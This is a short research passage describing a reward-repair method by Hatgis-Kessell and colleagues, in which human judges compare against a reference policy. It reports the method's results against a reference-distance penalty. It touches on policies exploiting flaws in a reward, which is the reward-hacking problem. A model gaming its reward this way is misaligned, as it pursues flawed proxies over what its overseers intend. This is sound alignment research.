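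Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed their repair method for such cases. It gives human judges the reference as a point of comparison, so the trained policy can move far from it. The method outperformed training on the original reward with a penalty for moving away from the reference. It also matched or beat the alternatives when the reference was a randomly initialised policy. In those experiments, though, the preferences came from the true reward, so the simulated judges did not overlook anything the policy could exploit.
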